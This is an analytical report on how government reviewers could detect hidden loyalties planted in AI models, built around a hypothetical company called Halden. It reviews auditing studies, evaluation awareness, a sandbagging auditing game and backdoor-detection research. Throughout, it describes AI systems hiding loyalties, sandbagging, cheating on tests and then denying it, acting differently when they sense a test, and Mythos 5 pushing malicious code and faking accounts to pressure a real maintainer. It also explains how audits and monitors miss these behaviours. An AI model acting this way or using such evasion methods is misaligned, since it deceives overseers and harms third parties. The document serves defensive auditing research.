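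A political slant can also create a security problem, which weakens the argument from severity. Just Security cites a finding by the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt mentioned subjects the CCP considers sensitive. Neither a test of political opinions nor a coding test without those subjects would have caught this. A hidden loyalty in a model that writes government software or briefs ministers could do much more harm than a biased shopping assistant.

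A basic test would require few of the institutes' scarce specialists. CAISI has already built a dataset, a scoring method and a set of comparison models for one principal. Testing for loyalty to a developer would require new questions, but not expertise in virology. Just Security estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a robust CAISI, including regular tests of Chinese models. Its proposed standards would also apply to American models, but they would measure alignment with a foreign adversary, so a model loyal to an American chief executive would pass.

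The best answer to the political objection is to limit what officials judge. A tester only has to decide whether the model treats Halden as it treats a comparable company, not whether Halden is a good company. The tester could take two bids, swap the company names and leave everything else unchanged. If a bid wins more often under Halden's name, with the same prices and the same record of fines, the name must be responsible. Swapping the names also answers the developer's most likely defence, that its product is better.

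This works less well for politicians. Two party leaders never have equivalent records, so someone has to choose which pairs to compare and which criticisms count as equally harsh. An official who reports to one of the leaders shouldn't make those choices. Reviewers could reduce the problem by publishing their pairs and questions after the test, or by using invented records under real names. Starting with commercial favouritism would still be sensible, because those comparisons are easier to defend.

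A test that compares the owner with similar parties also covers only the names on the tester's list. Reviewers would include Halden, its chief executive and its largest investors. They would probably not think of a paving firm that the chief executive quietly owns. They could ask Halden to disclose its executives' outside business interests, but a chief executive who had planted a loyalty to the paving firm would have a strong reason to leave it out.

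## Finding a hidden loyalty by testing behaviour

Suppose the reviewers now have the model Halden's customers will use and have been told to look for loyalties. They have only black-box access. They suspect the chief executive and have never heard of the paving firm.

Testers have four main methods. They can ask the model about its loyalties, write the start of its answer and let it finish, act out realistic situations with it, or compare how it treats two parties that differ only in name.

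### Questions, prompts and scenarios

The easiest way to look for a hidden loyalty is to ask the model about it, but a denial means little. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model attempted to cheat in some runs of the institute's hacking tests. When asked about the rules they had just tried to break, the models did not consistently admit the attempt, and they described it as wrong less than half the time, even though, as far as anyone knows, nobody had trained them to hide it.

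An admission can be misleading too, because a model pressed to reveal a secret may make one up. Lamerton and Roger used an AI judge to look for signs of a planted loyalty in their audits. It flagged 106 answers, but when they checked these by hand, they confirmed only 71.

To get past a denial the model was trained to give, a tester can write the opening words of its reply, such as "My loyalty is to", and let the model continue, which researchers call prefilling. A tester can also remove the formatting that marks a conversation, so that the model just continues a piece of text, or have the model write the user's messages as well as its own. These techniques need a more flexible interface than an ordinary chat window, but they don't require access to the model's weights.

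Having the model write the user's messages works surprisingly well. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a test model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. An AI investigator limited to ordinary chat rarely noticed. When the investigator could have the model write large batches of user messages, many of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the investigator identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. This is encouraging for Halden's reviewers, who are also looking for special treatment of one company's people.

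Testers increasingly use automated auditors to create realistic situations. The best-known, Petri, is open-source. A tester gives it a short instruction, such as "play a council officer comparing tenders". An AI model then invents the details, plays the officer and any software the officer uses, and talks with the model being tested for many turns. Another AI model reads the transcript and scores it for worrying behaviour.

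The fourth method, the matched comparison, is the name swap from the road bids example. A tester can combine it with the other three methods by running the same question, opening words or scenario with a different name.

*AuditBench* gives a rough idea of how well such tools work. It contains 56 test models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each set of tools, an AI investigator examined each model 16 times and ended each run with ten guesses at the planted behaviour. With chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, which all generated big batches of varied prompts, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Summaries from Petri's standard scenarios lowered it slightly, to 30.9%. Those scenarios mostly concern dramatic sabotage, and the investigator wasted time on leads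 they suggested.

Results varied widely with how the researchers had made the models. On the hardest group, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Allowing ten guesses was also generous, because a government could hardly make ten different accusations against Halden in the hope that one was true. However, the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is weak by the standards of late 2026. It sometimes misread the evidence it had, which a stronger investigator might not do.

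### Lamerton and Roger's experiment

Several of *AuditBench*'s behaviours appear in ordinary answers. In May 2026, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* studied a behaviour that is harder to find by chance. Lamerton and Roger took Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights and made each one loyal to a particular politician. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help the politician, the model encouraged the user, even towards violence. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant.

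In tests on new conversations, the loyalty appeared 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of the time for the three model sizes when the conditions were right. It appeared at most 2.5% of the time when the user had no extreme intent, and at most 1% when the user supported a different politician.

They also measured how far the models had changed in everyday conversations:

difference = average over tokens of Σ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)]

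P(v) and Q(v) are the probabilities that the original and altered models give to v as the next token, and the sum covers every possible token. Identical models score zero. The three loyal models scored between 0.0019 and 0.0043, so someone reading their ordinary answers would have noticed almost no difference.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models at five levels of prior knowledge. At each level they tried five fixed techniques: a direct question, two kinds of prefilling, plain text continuation, and having the model write the user's messages. They also ran 20 Petri audits on each model at each level.

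| Level | What the auditor knows | Best result from any fixed technique | Petri audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | No loyal behaviour |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% | No loyal behaviour |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the activation condition | 0% | No loyal behaviour |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the principal | 17% | Scores close to those of unmodified models |
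| 5 | The activation condition and the principal | 33% | Loyal behaviour in 40–50% of audits, but also in unmodified models |

Surprisingly, auditors at the third level found nothing, although they knew what kind of user would set the loyalty off and lacked only the name of the politician the user had to support. Auditors who knew the politician but not the condition did better. For them, a direct question exposed the loyalty in 17% of answers from the middle-sized model and 10% from each of the others.

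Government reviewers who suspect Halden's chief executive would therefore start at the fourth level, which is a better position than most auditors have. For the paving firm, they would start at the second level.

A rate of 10% might still be enough. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of containing a genuine admission, 30 answers would have a 96% chance of containing at least one. The hard part would be recognising it. Lamerton and Roger could discard the false admissions because they knew what they had planted, but Halden's reviewers would have many strange statements and no way to check them against a known loyalty.

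The Petri audits had a similar problem at the fifth level. People who read the transcripts found loyal behaviour in 40% of audits of the smallest loyal model, but they found loyal-looking behaviour in 70% of audits of the unaltered version, which had no loyalty. The unaltered version answered extreme prompts much as a loyal model would, so a reviewer who only counted bad answers would have identified the wrong model as loyal.

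Comparing a model's behaviour towards the real principal and towards similar people can help reveal a loyalty. Lamerton and Roger repeated the level-five audits of the middle-sized model with four other politicians in place of the real principal. The real principal stood out on three of Petri's four scoring scales. With the fixed techniques, the model revealed a loyalty to the real principal in 18% of answers and to the others in 4–8%. This is decent evidence but not proof, because there were only 50 answers per politician and the margins of error overlap. At the fourth level, where auditors didn't know the activation condition, Petri's scores showed no meaningful difference between the real principal and the others.

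An auditor could in theory try every combination of principal and condition. With 20 possible principals, 50 possible conditions and 20 audits of each pair, that would take 20,000 audits, each a long conversation that somebody has to score. Reviewers would have to start with the most likely combinations.

### Screening the training data

The experiment's most successful method examined training data and didn't involve talking to the loyal models. Lamerton and Roger gave another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, random samples of 100 training conversations and asked it to rate how concerning each was from 1 to 5, without telling it to look for a loyalty.

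When planted conversations made up 12.5% of the data, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were planted. At 6.25%, three of five were, and at 3.125%, one of three was. Those samples would have contained roughly 12, 6 and 3 planted conversations, so between a third and a half of them got the top rating. That is enough for testers, because they need only one odd conversation to start an investigation.

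But these planted conversations encouraged political violence, which is extremely conspicuous in training data. A road-bid summary that leaves out some old fines would probably get a 1. Lamerton and Roger also warn that more sophisticated data might evade screening entirely. Reviewers with black-box access can't use the method, because they don't have Halden's training data.

### How much the zeros show

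The models in this experiment were small, openly available and much weaker than anything Halden would sell, and they all had the same kind of loyalty. That loyalty also activated less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own, so a culprit with more resources might produce a model that behaved differently under audit.

The samples were small as well. Each zero for a fixed technique comes from 30 completions, and if the true rate were 10%, all 30 would still be zeros about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). The 95% interval for each zero extends up to 11%. Even that may be too narrow, because the 30 completions came from ten prompts used three times each.

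The zero detection rates are more convincing when pooled. Across the five techniques, there were 150 completions without a detection for each of the three model sizes at each of the three lower levels, which lowers the upper limit on each detection rate to about 2%. Black-box testers also failed to identify deliberately underperforming models in an auditing game that AISI ran. A clean result from auditors who don't know the principal should therefore not reassure anyone, though these results don't show that black-box audits can't find loyalties.

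### The arithmetic of rare activation

Reviewers could respond by running far more tests. If each test conversation has a probability p of triggering the loyalty, the chance that at least one of n independent tests triggers it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose, as before, that the loyalty affects one conversation in 10,000. After 3,000 tests, the reviewers have a 26% chance of having triggered it at least once. A 95% chance takes about 30,000 tests. They also have to recognise the behaviour when it appears, and if they would do so only half the time, they need about 60,000 tests.

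Customers run many more conversations than testers do. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions daily. If customers' conversations triggered the loyalty at the same rate as testers', say one in 10,000, a million conversations a day would trigger it about 100 times.

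"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" proposes a way to predict rare failures from a small test. For each test question, the method estimates the probability p that the model gives a bad answer, even if it has not yet given one. It converts p into a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten questions with the highest scores. Among these, the score tends to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of how rare a score that high is. Extending the line gives an estimate of how likely the model is to answer badly on the worst question in a much larger set.

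One set of forecasts, about requests for dangerous information, used 900 queries to predict the worst case among 90,000. The estimates were within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. This could save testers a great deal of work when they look for ordinary failures, such as a model that occasionally explains how to make a poison gas.

The method is less promising for a planted loyalty. Testers have to specify the bad behaviour in advance, and Jones and colleagues assume that test questions and customers' questions come from the same distribution. If none of the test bids comes from the paving firm, the scores reflect only the model's ordinary errors. Extending the line would predict more of those errors but would not reveal that the firm's bids get special treatment.

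The formula has the same weakness. If no test resembles the activation condition, p is zero and the chance of detection is zero, no matter how many tests evaluators run.

Knowing what to test helps reviewers much more than running extra tests. An afternoon spent looking up the chief executive's business interests could help more than a month of random prompts. If a tip-off led the reviewers to test bids from the paving firm, and one in ten of those bids triggered the loyalty, 29 tests would give them a 95% chance of seeing it.

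### When a model recognises the test

A test can meet the activation condition and still fail if the model recognises the test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) stresses the difference between recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

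Models do sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) describes an experiment on o3, an older OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. When researchers deleted the passages in which o3 speculated that it was in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The starting rates differ, presumably because the two comparisons used different tests or versions of the model, but in both, o3 took covert actions less often when its reasoning included these passages. A reviewer with ordinary black-box access couldn't repeat the experiment, because it requires editing the model's reasoning.

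Reading a model's reasoning is not enough either, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activations and found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, while the model mentioned a test only 0.8% of the time. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar gap that AISI found in two versions of Claude Opus. When AISI asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Unprompted mentions of testing fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the two versions, so a reviewer who counted only those would have thought the problem was shrinking.

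*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence on how often a model's awareness of being tested changes results, and calls it mixed. One group of researchers found that remarks about testing had little effect on the answers of openly available reasoning models, while another found that such remarks increased refusals in Kimi K2.5. Apollo Research wants evaluators to assume that awareness is always present and always distorts black-box results. That doesn't seem true of every test, but assuming it is a sensible precaution when the developer is a suspect.

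### AISI's replayed incident

A test that went wrong in July 2026 shows how hard it is to interpret a model's behaviour when the model may think nothing in the test is real. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times on several models, with access to the live internet. In ten of those runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that nobody was harmed.

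Mythos 5's reasoning treated the maintainer as a character in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the run to find out whether better information would have stopped the attack (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, October 2026). They restarted it from a summary of the model's earlier work and simulated everything the model did next, so that nothing reached the internet. Then they added up to 16 facts to the summary, all suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.

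After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said when asked separately that an attack would hurt a real person and was outside the task. It still attacked in every run the researchers observed, even after all 16 additions. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This makes it less likely that asking a model about a loyalty will reveal it. Halden's model might correctly answer that hiding a supplier's fines would be wrong, and then hide them in the next summary it writes.

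The institute also put eight models through 100 simulated hacking scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 never did. The newer Anthropic models also suspected far more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, although it identified the test's purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models had become better behaved or better at spotting tests.

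Bad behaviour in a test is therefore stronger evidence than good behaviour. The institute recommends that evaluators take bad behaviour seriously even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. If Halden's model favours the chief executive in a made-up tender, Halden can't dismiss the result just because the tender wasn't real. But reviewers who see the model treat everyone fairly in that test still don't know how it would handle a real tender.

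More realistic tests would help. Donnelly and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available model, remarked in its reasoning that it was answering a test question for 34.5% of items from a multiple-choice exam and 7.5% of messages from real users. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated sessions that none of the tested models could reliably tell from real use. Road bids are a good subject for such tests because councils produce real ones all the time. A reviewer could take actual tenders, change the names and a few details, and send them through an account that looks like any other customer's.

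### Models trained to pass

Halden's model could also pass without recognising the test. Suppose the company expected reviewers to compare pairs of road bids and adjusted the model until it handled such pairs fairly. The model would then pass because it treats those pairs fairly whoever sends them, but it could still slant a memo on competition law.

From outside, this looks the same as a model that recognises the test and behaves well because of it, but the remedies are different. A more realistic tender would help catch a model that looks for signs of testing, but not one that has simply learned to be fair with tenders. The experiment on o3 wouldn't help with the second model either, because there would be no reasoning about testing to delete. Reviewers would need kinds of task that Halden didn't anticipate.

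Even in research, it can be difficult to tell whether a model has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that models trained on documents about how evaluations are designed got better safety scores without ever mentioning that they were in a test. They may have recognised the tests silently or picked up a habit of answering that kind of question safely, and the scores alone don't show which.

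Reviewers should therefore write new questions for each review and vary the type of task. A developer can prepare for another set of road bids more easily than for a request to draft a eulogy for a rival's founder.

### Loyalties that these tests can find

Behavioural tests work best on loyalties that often affect a model's answers. In *AuditBench*, plain chat reliably exposed flattery, attempts to bond emotionally with the user, and self-promotion, because these appeared in ordinary answers. If Halden's model favoured the company in one relevant comparison out of 50, reviewers would need about 150 comparisons for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once, and more comparisons to show that it wasn't an accident.

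Testing can also find crude loyalties, because they produce behaviour that a reader can recognise. Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's opinions are an example of such behaviour, whether or not a loyalty caused them. A subtle change of emphasis is harder to find, because reviewers would need large matched samples to detect it.

Broad loyalties could be easier or harder to find than narrow ones. A model that favours the chief executive's interests everywhere has many more chances to reveal its loyalty than one that acts only when a particular firm bids, and reviewers don't have to guess the exact situation. But if the model also judges when acting is safe, it may behave perfectly during a review. Nobody has yet tested black-box auditors on a model with that much judgement, so the experiments so far provide little evidence about the most dangerous case.

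With a few weeks and black-box access, reviewers would do best to start with matched comparisons for the principals they can name, using several kinds of realistic tasks. They could then have the model write thousands of user messages and look for names that appear unexpectedly often. If a small paving company kept appearing, for example, they could look up who owns it. On the hardest models in *AuditBench*, however, generating user messages worked barely better than ordinary chat.

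## What access to a model's internals and training records adds

Suppose Halden now also gives the reviewers a copy of its model's weights, so they can inspect the model's activations and train the copy further. AISI tested its own researchers with that kind of access in an exercise published in December 2025. One team played a deceptive developer and another tried to catch it.

### AISI's auditing game

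*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests to hide an ability. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, scored at least ten percentage points lower on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password. The other three hid nothing, but the red team could give any of the models odd habits to confuse investigators.

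The blue team, also three or four people, had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. It had the models' weights, their test results and a weaker model it knew to be honest. It didn't know how the red team had trained the five models, and it wasn't allowed to work out which public models they came from. It also couldn't compare the five with one another, because a real reviewer would usually have only one suspect model. The red team couldn't train its models to defeat tools that read activations.

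In the first stage, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and inspect activations. In the second stage, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. To win, it had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that each honest model was. A referee also had to find its evidence understandable.

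| Model | What it was | Blue team's confidence in sandbagging, first stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid abilities on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hid only its hacking ability | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a padded copy of the weak comparison model | 95% | 95% |

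The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first stage and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. After the first stage, the blue team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

Transcripts misled the blue team in both directions. Cedar's wrong answers looked very much like those of a genuinely weaker model, so they didn't expose it. The honest models had quirks that looked like evidence against them. An AI system that helped to read the transcripts suggested that Baobab, which had scored 49.9% on a science test, was aiming for a score that was neither too high nor too low. Yew was the weak comparison model with extra layers that only made it look bigger. The blue team expected more from a model of its apparent size and found it suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed.

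Trying different prompts worked no better. The blue team hoped that the right instructions would sharply improve only the sandbagging models, but honest models improved too, even with random, unrelated prompts. Yew improved more than Cedar.

The most useful method in the first stage was probably the linear probe, a simple formula that turns a model's activations into a score:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

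The h values are activations. To set the w values and b, the blue team recorded each model's activations while it played an honest or a dishonest character, then fitted the formula to tell the two apart. A high score on a test answer means that the model's internal state resembles its state when it played the dishonest character.

Cedar's probe scores were high across many tests, and no other model showed the same pattern. But the probes also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and they didn't work at all on Oak. Maple looked suspicious because the blue team had compared its scores with too small a sample of ordinary conversations. With so many conflicting signals, the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on Cedar's scores, which were the correct signal.

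Training worked better. The blue team trained a suspected model on a single transcript of a stronger model solving a test question, then checked whether the suspected model's score rose on the rest of the test. This restored Cedar's hidden abilities, and the team's confidence that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. The team missed Oak because it ran out of time to train it on hacking tasks. It trained Oak on other subjects, saw no improvement in hacking, and cleared it despite having suspected it earlier. Later analysis showed that training on one hacking example would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

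That large rise also shows why training can't prove that anyone hid an ability. Oak's password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, which means much of the 35-point gain had nothing to do with the password. Honest models improved too. One example raised Baobab's score on a hard science test by ten points, and the comparison model gained ten points on a reasoning test. In a commentary on the game, Taylor, Black and colleagues point out that a password-locked model has the same structure as an honest model that nobody has prompted well, because some change of circumstances makes either one do better. A company accused of sandbagging could therefore say that its model had only needed more training.

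### From hidden abilities to hidden loyalties

This game is the closest public test of a national institute against a deceptive developer. Taylor and colleagues say that training sandbagging directly into the models represents a malicious developer trying to fool evaluators, and may make the models harder to catch than ones that learned to sandbag by accident. The red team's effort mattered a great deal. In a practice game where the red team barely tried, the blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models and accused no honest ones.

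The result still comes from a small sample of ten models across both games and only one blue team. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier game in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective, but that game included no innocent models, so the teams didn't have to avoid false accusations. Halden's reviewers would have to, since they wouldn't know whether there was anything to find.

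The most successful method in AISI's game doesn't transfer well to loyalties. Investigators can train a model towards the correct answer to a hacking puzzle and see what happens, but there is no correct answer that would make a model disloyal to Halden's chief executive. Reviewers could train the model on a fair summary of a paving bid, with the fines included, but they would already have to suspect the paving firm to choose that example. Training on fair summaries of other subjects might have no effect, just as training Oak on other subjects had no effect on its hacking.

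Removing a loyalty is also less useful to reviewers than restoring an ability. To measure how well a model can hack, reviewers need only one copy that performs at full strength. If they happened to train a loyalty out of their copy of Halden's model, customers would still get the original, and the reviewers might not know they had removed anything.

False alarms remain a problem. Every large model behaves in some strange ways, and people who expect to find deception will see it in that behavior. The blue team also spent 240 person-hours, or six working weeks for one person, on five models much smaller than frontier models.

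### The kinds of deeper access

In May 2026 Apollo Research, with the auditing organisation AVERI, listed the minimum access that outside evaluators need: a model's raw reasoning, its activations, versions with fewer safeguards, the tools it uses, and permission to fine-tune it (train it further). If a company can weaken a model's internal representation of being tested, outside evaluators should be able to do so too. They should also get whatever the company's own evaluators had, unless the company can show that they don't need it.

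Apollo wrote this list for models that might deceive people on their own initiative, and it leaves out earlier checkpoints and training records, which matter more when the developer is under suspicion. Giving outside evaluators the same access as insiders also offers less protection at Halden, because the chief executive may withhold information from the company's own evaluators.

| Access | What it could reveal about a loyalty | What government reviewers are known to have had |
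|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning | Whether the model considers the principal's interests before it answers | AISI has analysed Mythos 5's reasoning |
| Fewer safeguards | Tendencies that refusals would otherwise cover up | Developers frequently give CAISI such versions |
| Activations | Whether the model treats one person or company as special | Possible for models with public weights, such as DeepSeek's; unclear for others |
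| Fine-tuning | Behaviour that appears or disappears after a little training | Possible for models with public weights; unclear for others |
| Earlier checkpoints | When a tendency appeared, and what changed | No clear public evidence |
| Training data and logs | The examples that taught the tendency, and who approved them | No clear public evidence |

American reviewers can get their deepest access to Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. According to the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, probes and fine-tuning need deeper access than companies often grant to outside evaluators. The institute was writing about evaluators in general, so this doesn't show how much access it gets from any particular developer.

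A model's raw reasoning could provide the clearest evidence of intent. If Halden's model wrote "this would hurt the chief executive" before it skipped a page of leaked accounts, the company would struggle to call the omission a mistake. But a model needs to reason about a loyalty only if it has to work out what would serve the principal. Cedar and Oak had learned directly when to do badly, so they didn't need to reason about it. A narrow loyalty could work the same way.

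Access to a model's activations can help reviewers when its written reasoning doesn't reveal a hidden loyalty. Apollo describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed two of its models' internal signals that they were being tested, and some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased. Reviewers could do the same while Halden's model summarised bids, but this would expose a hidden loyalty only if the model was behaving well because it recognised the test.

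Access to earlier checkpoints would let reviewers compare a model with its previous versions. AISI's blue team couldn't do this. Its rules barred it from identifying the original models because a comparison would have exposed the lost abilities. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a study in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after narrow further training, and identified the subject of that training significantly more accurately than methods based on prompting alone. With a checkpoint from before Halden planted its loyalty, reviewers might notice that the final model had learned something about paving firms. But they would depend on Halden to provide the right checkpoint, and a year of ordinary training between the two would make the difference hard to find among thousands of others.

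### Looking for a loyalty in the activations

Forethought points out that signs that a model treats one person or company as special may be hard to recognise, because a model has internal representations of everyone it has learned about. Halden's model has probably learned more about Halden's chief executive than about other executives simply because Halden made it. A narrow loyalty may also depend on a direct association between a situation and a response, which would leave less to find than a general goal would.

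*AuditBench* gives mixed evidence on whether internal tools help. On the models that were easiest to audit, five such tools raised the AI investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models most strongly trained against confessing, they lowered it by about four percentage points. Some individual gains were large. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when specific laws came up, and the investigator identified this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in 14 with a tool that describes activations in plain language. A tool that pushed models towards honesty made the investigator worse overall, partly because it also led models to report faults they didn't have.

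Several researchers have since tried to find planted behaviours without knowing what they are looking for. The method in Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, starts with a public model that the investigators assume is clean. They train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns to imitate the suspect's everyday behaviour but has no chance to learn a behaviour that those prompts never set off. The investigators then give both models new prompts and measure how much they disagree:

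disagreement = Σ (1 − cos θₗ)

θₗ is the angle between the two models' activations at layer l, one of the successive stages of the calculation. If the activations point in the same direction at every layer, the disagreement is zero.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested this on 518 groups of ten prompts. One suspect model produced a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, and prompts about obsession with other fictional series scored 2.7. Prompts near the activation condition also stood out, so an investigator would not have needed the exact condition. This suggests that questions about paving contracts might stand out to Halden's reviewers even if none named the right firm.

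The planted behaviour most like a political loyalty was a slant towards redistribution. It appeared only when a user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Prompts that met both conditions scored 7.0. This was the lowest result among eight models with planted backdoors, but it was far above 1.6, the threshold for the top 5%.

The results were weaker on two Chinese models released by companies. Politically sensitive prompts scored 5.0 on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 but only 0.9 on a DeepSeek model, where neither of the two relevant groups ranked in the top ten. Haselhorst and colleagues say that even a strong signal can't show whether anyone intended the behaviour.

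The method has other limits that matter for Halden. All the suspect models had between seven and nine billion weights, and testing a frontier model would require a clean public model that could imitate it. The researchers had also deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the planted behaviours. A broad loyalty is outside the method's scope, because it might affect the ordinary prompts, and the clean model would then learn to imitate it. When the researchers tried to make the Harry Potter behaviour evade detection, it became unreliable. In one version, though, the warning signal fell to the edge of the top 5% while the behaviour still appeared about half the time it should have, and a loyalty that worked that often might be enough for Halden's chief executive.

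Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner tries to make a model repeat planted examples that it memorised in training, then searches them for recurring phrases that might be triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls this a significant advance but warns that it could miss triggers that vary or depend on context. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorised examples when they tried the scanner on one of their own models. There may also be no phrase to recover if the loyalty is broad, because, as *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* notes, such a loyalty doesn't need a fixed trigger.

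Probes can also detect when a model starts to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a test on models with planted backdoors in which probes ranked a misbehaving example above a normal one more than 99% of the time. The probes worked without any information about the trigger. They might do worse on another family of models, or on one that a developer had trained to evade them. They also have to be running when the loyalty activates, so they suit monitoring a model in use better than a short review. If Halden operated the monitor, its leaders could tamper with that as well.

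Even a reliable internal signal may not explain the behaviour. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can try to interpret. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But switching those features off rarely stopped the change of language, and switching them on rarely caused it. Halden's reviewers might likewise find a feature that responds to the chief executive's name but be unable to show that it affects the model's advice.

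### What theory rules out

No detection tool is guaranteed to find every planted behaviour. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved versions of this for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. In their example, a bank pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by making a tiny change to it. The backdoor is undetectable if no tester with realistic computing power can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one.

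They proved two main results, which rest on different assumptions:

- **For a tester with black-box access**, the result covers any classifier. If secure digital signatures exist, the tester can't find even one input on which the altered and original models differ.
- **For a tester with the complete model and its training data**, the result covers only two simple kinds of model. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve efficiently. One concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and the other concerns structure hidden in random data.

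Neither white-box result covers the large language models that Halden and its competitors sell. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to models trained by any method, provided that the developer then obfuscates them, rewriting them so that they still work but nobody can understand how. This extension needs a much stronger cryptographic assumption, and the paper leaves open whether a weaker one would be enough. The paper also shows how similar backdoors could work in language models. But developers don't normally obfuscate language models, so a reviewer who received an obfuscated one would have good reason to ask why.

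The proofs also depend on a secret key, which some loyalties don't have. Halden's paving-firm loyalty activates when the firm submits a bid, and anyone who tests the model with such a bid can set it off. It may be hard to find, but it isn't undetectable in Goldwasser and colleagues' sense. The proofs would be more relevant if the firm had to include a secret signal in each bid. They rule out a general guarantee from testing, but they don't show that reviewers would miss the kinds of loyalty Halden is most likely to want.

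### Banerjee's case for the defenders

Dave Banerjee, who co-wrote *AI Integrity*, is more optimistic. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (May 2026), he argues that planted loyalties are easier to defend against than accidental misalignment. He gives five reasons, but most are weaker when the developer's leaders are the suspects.

His first point is that a method for planting loyalties may also provide a way to detect them. Defenders could use the method on their own models, study the traces it leaves, and look for the same traces elsewhere. He calls this a weak claim because it is only a possibility. It also assumes that defenders are at least as skilled as the culprit and have at least as much computing power, but a government institute has much less than a frontier developer.

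He also expects culprits to use AI systems for the technical work. They would have to tell those systems what they wanted in fairly plain language, so defenders could monitor conversations between staff and AI instead of trying to understand the AI itself. This would work well against a rogue engineer, but Banerjee says senior executives can bypass security and monitoring, and at Halden they also control the conversation records.

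Catching a culprit once can also stop that person from trying again. A company can dismiss an engineer, and a prosecutor can charge one. Removing a chief executive is harder, particularly one who controls the board, but a public finding would at least warn customers.

The remaining two reasons are more convincing. The list of plausible principals is short. Banerjee estimates about 25 high-priority ones, or between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes every insider with access to training. The shorter list would include Halden's chief executive but not the paving firm, so reviewers could test specifically for loyalty to the chief executive.

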